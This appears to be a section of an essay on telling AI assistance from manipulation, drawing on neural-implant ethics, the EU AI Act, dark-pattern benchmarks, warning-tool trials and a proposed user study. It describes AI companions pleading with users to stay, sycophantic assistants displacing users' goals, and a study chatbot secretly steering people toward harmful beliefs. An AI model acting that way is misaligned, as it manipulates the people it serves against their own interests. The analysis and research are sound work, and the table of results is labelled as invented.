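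In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas say the debate about nudges has converged on three requirements: people should be able to notice a nudge, it should not undermine their reasoning, and they should find it easy to resist. They apply these requirements to imaginary patients with implants and add one about consent. TRICK stands for transparency, rationality, irresistibility and consent kinetics.

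A patient called Maria easily meets the requirements taken from the nudging debate. Her implant predicts epileptic seizures and prevents them with electrical pulses, and an app tells her about each intervention so that she can block it. Her seizures fall from one a week to one or two a year, and she loses much of the fear that used to distort her judgment. Other patients show why the requirements cannot be absolute:

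- Maya finds the warning of a seizure almost as disabling as the seizure itself, so she chooses a "stealth mode" in which the implant works without notifying her. Kiener and Douglas conclude that patients should know in general what their implant does (*type transparency*), but should hear about each intervention (*token transparency*) only when that helps them.
- Robert's implant evens out the emotional swings of bipolar disorder. It also suppresses his anxiety whenever he considers a stressful job far from his family and therapist, so he takes the job and his health suffers. But a trauma patient whose implant dulls his emotions for a while may become able to benefit from therapy. A temporary loss of judgment can therefore increase autonomy in the long run.
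- Alex's implant makes him feel tired when he needs a rest to avoid a seizure. He can hardly resist the feeling, but it helps him do what he wants to do anyway, which is to stay healthy.

The part about consent is the most original. Victor, a pianist, agrees to an implant for bipolar disorder and unexpectedly loses his passion for music. When the implant later makes his fingers less nimble, he turns down alternatives that would preserve his playing, because he no longer cares about it. He understands the facts and would pass a test of decision-making capacity. Kiener and Douglas still think it would be reckless for his doctors to simply accept his continued consent, because the implant has removed his main reason to refuse.

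Kiener and Douglas would have the doctors discuss the decision with Victor several times, or weaken or pause the implant while he decides. The doctors could also have asked him before treatment how to handle his later consent, and his answer would be what the paper calls *meta-consent*. Kiener and Douglas want equal scrutiny when an implant leads a patient to withdraw consent, although doctors may not be able to treat him against his will.

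TRICK was built for patients who agreed to treatment from someone trying to help them, so it leaves out why a designer chose a particular influence and who gains from it. An assistant might earn a commission by steering Taylor, who is undecided, toward a certain career. It could tell her openly that it tries to influence career choices, leave her judgment intact and be easy to ignore. It would then meet the TRICK criteria fairly well and still serve the developer more than Taylor.

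### What Article 5 bans

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the relevant part of the EU's AI Act. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits companies from selling or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision."
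3. Someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion rule, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the bans took effect on February 2, 2025, and that authorities have to assess each case individually.

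Two days later, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret the bans, the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The stated purpose is to protect individual autonomy and well-being. The Commission expects a company that offers a general chatbot to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before releasing it. Fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly.

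The EU AI Act goes further in some respects than theories of manipulation that require secrecy or intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on subliminal techniques applies even if people know about the technique but cannot resist it. The Act also covers effects, not just objectives. But the law firm Freshfields reports that "merely incidental" manipulative behavior may fall outside the ban under certain conditions, so it is unclear how the Act treats a companion app that learned in training to send guilt-inducing messages nobody scripted.

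Consent can also matter under the guidelines. One of their examples, reported by WSGR Data Advisor, is a language-learning program that may use subliminal techniques if it is transparent and respects the user's autonomy.

Requiring significant harm excludes most of the influence that users of assistants are likely to encounter. A woman lost half an hour of sleep because of the companion app's bedtime message, and even if a year of such nights harmed her significantly, somebody would have to connect the harm to the messages. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines call for a plausible or reasonably likely causal link. They count "dark patterns", designs that trick or pressure users, as manipulative or deceptive techniques when such designs are likely to cause significant harm.

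A high threshold makes sense for a ban with such large fines, but it is a poor guide for testing. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers are not permitted to deliberately cause real harm in an experiment, and that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society. A developer can also observe manipulative replies before releasing a model, when it has not yet harmed anyone.

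### A combined list

The criteria below combine these proposals with the clinical cases and the experiments on AI. Nobody has yet tested them as a set.

| Criterion | What it guards against | Necessary or a matter of degree |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the target state and can change it | A system that pursues somebody else's aim | Being able to change it is necessary; how precisely the user chose it is a matter of degree |
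| The user would still accept the influence after learning how it works and why the system uses it | Influence that depends on ignorance | Degree |
| If the influence bypasses reasoning, the user gave informed consent to that kind of influence | Changes the user never had a chance to weigh | Necessary |
| The user's understanding and ability to choose stay intact | Loss of the judgment needed to notice a bad result | Degree, above a minimum |
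| The user endorses the change before it happens, afterward and during a break from use | Approval that the system itself produced | Degree |
| Nobody has engineered a cost of stopping | Use that continues because leaving is hard | Necessary |
| The benefit is the user's | Gains for a company at the user's expense | Degree |

Consent to bypassing is necessary because it separates ordinary brain stimulation from manipulation, and the person must be competent when they give it. Someone who becomes manic during treatment may be temporarily unable to change the target, but they can agree to this before treatment starts.

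An engineered deterrent to stopping is one that someone added to keep people from leaving, such as an AI companion's pleas to stay. The return of a patient's symptoms and the sadness of losing a companion are not engineered. An engineered deterrent is acceptable when the person asked for it, as when a smoker chooses to pay a deposit that he loses if he leaves a program early.

The explanation criterion is whether people still accept an influence after it is explained to them. Acceptance is a better test than whether the influence still works, because an influence can keep working on people who have rejected it, as a guilt trip often does. Acceptance is a matter of degree, because people may reject a useful method for a bad reason and their answers depend on how the explanation is worded.

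Assistance can temporarily reduce a person's understanding and choice if the person agreed to this and can recover them, as with the trauma patient. The person must at least keep enough judgment to recognize a bad result and stop, or have arranged in advance for someone trustworthy to do so.

Endorsement at all three points would be strong evidence of assistance, but requiring it beforehand would rule out some good treatments for depression. Benefit is a matter of degree because a company can profit from helping people, and an honest coach can fail to help.

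Adding the criteria up into a score would be a mistake. Good advice does not make it acceptable for an app to show pleading messages to users who try to leave. But failing a necessary criterion does not always make a system manipulative. A surgeon who implants a device without valid consent commits a serious wrong, but it is not manipulation if the current only relieves a tremor.

### Four cases

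The criteria give different results in these cases:

- A man who panics before presentations asks an assistant for eight weeks of coaching, including pep talks.
- A companion app, trained to prolong conversations, makes a woman increasingly attached to it.
- Alice's assistant soothes away her worries about her health until she no longer wants to eat well.
- A man asks whether he was wrong to shout at his brother. An assistant trained on approval tells him that he was right to stand up for himself.

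| Criterion | Anxiety coaching | Companion | Alice's health goal | The quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, changeable target | Yes | No, the company chose long conversations | No, the assistant replaced her goal | Partly, since he wanted a judgment and got comfort |
| Accepts it after an explanation | Probably | Probably not | Not at first; perhaps later | Probably not |
| Consent to bypassing | Yes, for the pep talks | No | No | No |
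| Understanding and choice | Probably better | Mostly intact | Less attention to real risks | He hears one side |
| Endorses before, after and in a break | Probably | Unknown | No before, yes after | Yes after; otherwise unknown |
| No engineered cost of stopping | Yes | No, it pleads with her | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit to the user | Yes, if he panics less | Some, but the design favors the company | More satisfaction, worse health | Brief relief |

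The coaching is assistance, but it would stop being assistance if the company warned the man, without evidence, that his panic would return unless he renewed his subscription. The company would then have deliberately made it harder for him to stop.

The companion fails every necessary criterion because a training process selected its messages to keep the woman in the conversation, and she never agreed to that. Her attachment to it is not why it fails, since she might have asked for company in the evenings and become just as fond of an app that said good night when she did.

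Alice's case is the easiest to overlook, because she is satisfied, competent and free to leave. A survey taken after the change would show nothing wrong, so her earlier statement of what she wanted is essential evidence. If her doctor had told her that her test results were now normal, she might have relaxed her diet just as much, but for a good reason that she could check. The assistant, by contrast, soothed her because that made her easier to satisfy.

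In the quarrel, the reassurance works because the man takes it for a judgment. If he learned that the assistant would probably have told his brother the same thing, the reassurance would mean much less to him. If he had instead asked for a few kind words to calm down, the same reply would be closer to a pep talk. Either way, his brother may not get an apology. The criteria concern the user's autonomy, so a system can meet them all and still help its user treat someone else badly.

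### Where the criteria conflict

Alice's instruction to refuse unhealthy food is worthless if she can cancel it whenever she likes, but if she can't, the assistant has power over her. Meta-consent can avoid both problems by having the assistant ask, when she gives the instruction, how she wants to be able to cancel it. She might choose to have any change take effect the next morning, so that she could still change her mind, but not simply because she is hungry.

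A full explanation can also reduce the benefit. Maya is better off not hearing about each seizure her implant prevents, and a nervous speaker may not want to be reminded during a pep talk that it leaves out his weaknesses. Type transparency is usually enough in such cases. The speaker should know beforehand that the coach will be one-sided and be able to ask for a balanced assessment afterward.

Breaks are harder to arrange when people depend on a system. Temporarily reducing the stimulation current, or giving users a plainer version of an AI companion for a week, would be kinder than stopping outright, but it would provide weaker evidence because some of the influence would continue.

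When a person's answers before and after a change disagree, neither should automatically take priority. The later answer deserves more weight if it persists after a break and an explanation, and if the person's reasons refer to something they learned. The earlier answer deserves less weight if the illness being treated shaped it. These criteria would favor the later answer of a recovered patient who now values her friendships, and the answer Bob gave before he became a conspiracy theorist. They do not settle every case, and a doctor or developer will sometimes have to either leave the person alone or accept a charge of paternalism.

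### What benchmarks can check

The easiest tests to run examine a model's replies without involving users. On ImpactBench, described earlier, models were weakest at helping users learn and develop skills. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark, DarkBench, which found dark patterns in about half of the conversations tested across 14 models. The patterns include sycophancy, favoring particular brands, and "sneaking", which means adding or altering content beyond what the user intended without making this clear.

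Benchmarks like these can reveal warning signs, such as replies that favor a company's products, but they cannot show whether a user's goals changed or whether the user would endorse the change. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, and they doubt that simulated users can stand in for real ones.

### Tools that warn users

Two trials from 2026 tested tools that point out manipulation while it is happening. They bear directly on whether an influence survives being explained.

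In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer people toward a harmful belief. For instance, it might encourage someone who asked about managing money to take large risks. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a label marked each manipulative reply, and users could click it to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

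People without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points toward the harmful belief on a scale from 0 to 100, while people with warnings moved 3.3 points, so about a fifth of the effect remained. The warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations but their intention to follow its advice by only 0.52. Even with the warnings, 40.5% of users' messages showed no resistance, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives.

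This is a large effect, but the chatbot reported its own tactics to the tool, which would not happen in real use. When two of the researchers labeled 100 replies by hand, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier that saw only the text hardly agreed with them. The trial also had no honest chatbot, so it cannot show whether people were resisting manipulation in particular or distrusting any adviser that came with a warning.

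Poonsiriwong and colleagues did use a separate classifier. Their tool, AI Watchdog, is an animated dog beside the chat that barks when the classifier detects a dark pattern. In the trial, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used ten scripted dark patterns. For example, the chatbot might describe one hotel far more warmly than another that was cheaper and better reviewed. The researchers recorded how often people went along with the suggestion.

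| Version of the tool | Result |
|---|---|
| No tool | People followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions |
| A warning at the time, which people could dismiss | 53.7%, a significant reduction |
| A warning at the time, which people had to answer in writing | 63.0%, which could be chance |
| A briefing on dark patterns beforehand, with or without a writing exercise | No significant reduction |

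Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the warning with a written answer would work best. The trial had only 150 people across five groups, too few to rank the versions with confidence.

People rarely recognized the manipulation, even when a warning helped them resist it. Participants could mark any message they found manipulative, but 80% never correctly marked one. Participants marked only 4.0% of the sycophantic messages but followed 77.0% of the suggestions that came with them. An evaluation that only asked users whether an assistant had manipulated them would therefore miss most of the manipulation. Evaluations need to measure what people decide and want, and compare the results with those of people who were not exposed to the same influence.

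### Designing an evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant's habit of validating users helps them or gradually replaces their goals. The following trial would test most of the criteria:

1. Before using the assistant, participants write down two or three goals, what would count as progress, and any change in themselves that they would not want.
2. The researchers randomly assign each person to no assistant or to a version with a low, medium or high dose of validation. As far as possible, the versions give the same information and advice.
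3. Participants use the assistant for four weeks. Beyond a short required session, any further use is unpaid and they can stop whenever they like, so the researchers can see how much people want to use it.
4. Everyone then goes a week without the assistant. At the end, they reread their original goals, see how their answers have changed, and say whether they endorse each change.
5. A friend or relative rates the participant at the start, after the four weeks and after the break, without knowing which version the person used.
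6. Participants answer questions about their sense of agency at the same three points.
7. Finally, the researchers explain truthfully how the assistant influenced people and why its developer might want that. Participants then say whether they still accept the influence.

Varying the dose of validation helps show whether it changes people's goals. If it does, a higher dose should usually change them more, although Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness. The group without an assistant shows how far goals drift on their own in five weeks, so it serves as a practical version of the inaction baseline.

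The last step is adapted from Smith and colleagues, who revealed the chatbot's hidden aim at the end and had participants rate its advice again. Ratings fell whether or not people had seen warnings. Revealing any hidden influence will probably lower ratings somewhat, so the people who used the low-dose version need an equally detailed explanation. The difference between the two groups' drops is more informative than either drop alone.

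### Measuring agency

As a starting point for the questions about agency, *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency* (Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers usually study responsibility, privacy, authenticity and trust separately, although patients experience them as intertwined. In one of its examples, a closed-loop implant for depression stops a woman called Cora from feeling sad at a funeral. She may wonder whether the device caused this or whether she never cared much about the person who died, and could come to doubt both her feelings and her memory of the relationship.

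Their interview guide, the Qualitative Agentive Competency Tool (Q-ACT), covers four abilities. They wrote it for users of neural devices and expect researchers to tailor it. The questions in the right-hand column show one way to adapt it for an assistant.

| Ability | Possible question for an assistant's user |
|---|---|
| Exercising control | When you send a message the assistant drafted, do you feel responsible for it? |
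| Negotiating access | Do you decide what the assistant knows about you? |
| Integrating changes into the self | Have you or others noticed changes in you, and are you comfortable with them? |
| Trusting oneself | Do you trust your judgment when the assistant isn't available? |

Schönau and colleagues also explain why the evaluation needs a friend or relative. A patient may become more impulsive after DBS without noticing, while the family is baffled by the change. Other patients feel inauthentic although nobody else sees anything out of character. Neither view is automatically correct, so a disagreement is a reason to interview both people.

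The Q-ACT guides a conversation and does not produce a score. Researchers who need one could add the Sense of Agency Scale. One part measures how far people feel in control of their body, mind and surroundings, and the other measures how helpless they feel. *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale* (Bart, Wenke and Rieger, 2023) tested the scale in German and found it only moderately stable over time, so it is better for comparing groups than for judging one person. Both parts measure general beliefs about agency, which may hardly change in a month even if an assistant has taken over someone's messages to their partner.

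Wording matters too. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* warns that a patient may use "autonomy" to mean independence when the researcher means self-determination. A man who lets an assistant run his calendar becomes less independent, but he may govern his life as well as before.

### An invented result

The figures in this table are invented, to show how such a trial could change a decision. Each group has 400 people.

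| Invented outcome | No assistant | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant after four weeks (0–100) | – | 64 | 70 | 77 |
| Made progress on their main goal | 31% | 42% | 41% | 30% |
| Endorsed their changes during the break | 71% | 70% | 66% | 52% |
| Still accepted the influence after the explanation | – | 68% | 60% | 37% |

A developer who looked only at satisfaction would release the high-dose version, which scores 13 points above the low-dose one. But its endorsement rate is 18 percentage points lower (52% versus 70%), so about one more person in every six ends up with changes they do not endorse. The standard error of that difference is √(0.70 × 0.30/400 + 0.52 × 0.48/400), or about 3.4 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 11 to 25 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

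The other rows help explain the fall. People with the high dose made no more progress than people with no assistant, so the extra validation seems to have canceled the benefit of the advice. Many also rejected the influence once they understood it. Before concluding that this was manipulation, the researchers should check whether people were just in a bad mood because they missed the assistant. If so, they would probably have rated other things lower during the break too, and their endorsement might recover when they got the assistant back.

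The medium dose is harder to decide on. It raises satisfaction by 6 points and lowers endorsement by 4, but the confidence interval for endorsement runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 10. The developer could release the low-dose version or run a larger trial, but halving the width of the interval would take four times as many people.

Endorsement does not always fall when something goes wrong. If the assistant affected people as it did Alice, satisfaction and endorsement might both stay high while progress on the original goals collapsed. The developer would then have to examine why people had dropped their goals. A knee injury is a good reason to give up on running a marathon, but a month of hearing that you are already perfect may not be.

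### What blinding, cost and ethics rule out

Blinding can hide the dose but not whether a participant has an assistant, so expectations will affect any comparison with the no-assistant group. Some friends and relatives will also guess the dose from what the participant tells them. The explanation has to come last because it ends the blinding.

The researchers face a version of the problem they are studying, because participants who knew from the start that the trial was about manipulation would watch for it and behave differently. Kiener and Douglas's idea of delayed disclosure is a reasonable compromise. Participants can agree at the start to use an assistant whose style may affect their feelings and goals, knowing they will learn the details later and can leave at any time.

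Time limits the trial more than money does. Four hundred people per group is just enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size Ibrahim and colleagues found for sycophancy. At the $14 an hour that Smith and colleagues paid, 20 ten-minute sessions and two hours of questionnaires would cost about $75 per user. Including the group without an assistant and paying each friend or relative for an hour would bring total payments to roughly $120,000. A large developer can easily afford that, though many university teams cannot. But a study of five years of companionship would take five years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

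The trial also could not detect rare effects. If an assistant harms only the 2% of people who are most susceptible, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, each group of 400 would include about eight such people. The developer would need either a far larger trial or a separate one that deliberately recruited vulnerable people, and the second option is ethically difficult.

Trials of brain stimulators are even smaller, and some have only a handful of patients. Researchers can instead compare each patient's answers over several periods with different settings, if the effects of one setting fade before the next begins. But they cannot leave a patient severely depressed for a week to complete the comparison.

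Researchers cannot ethically gather the most direct evidence of serious harm. They may not assign a suicidal person to a flattering assistant, and they should stop a trial if participants begin to deteriorate. A trial can therefore show that an influence weakens endorsement or displaces goals, but rarely that it causes the significant harm that Article 5 requires. Evidence of such harm has to come from real use, through complaints, medical reports and comparisons between groups of users who received an update at different times.
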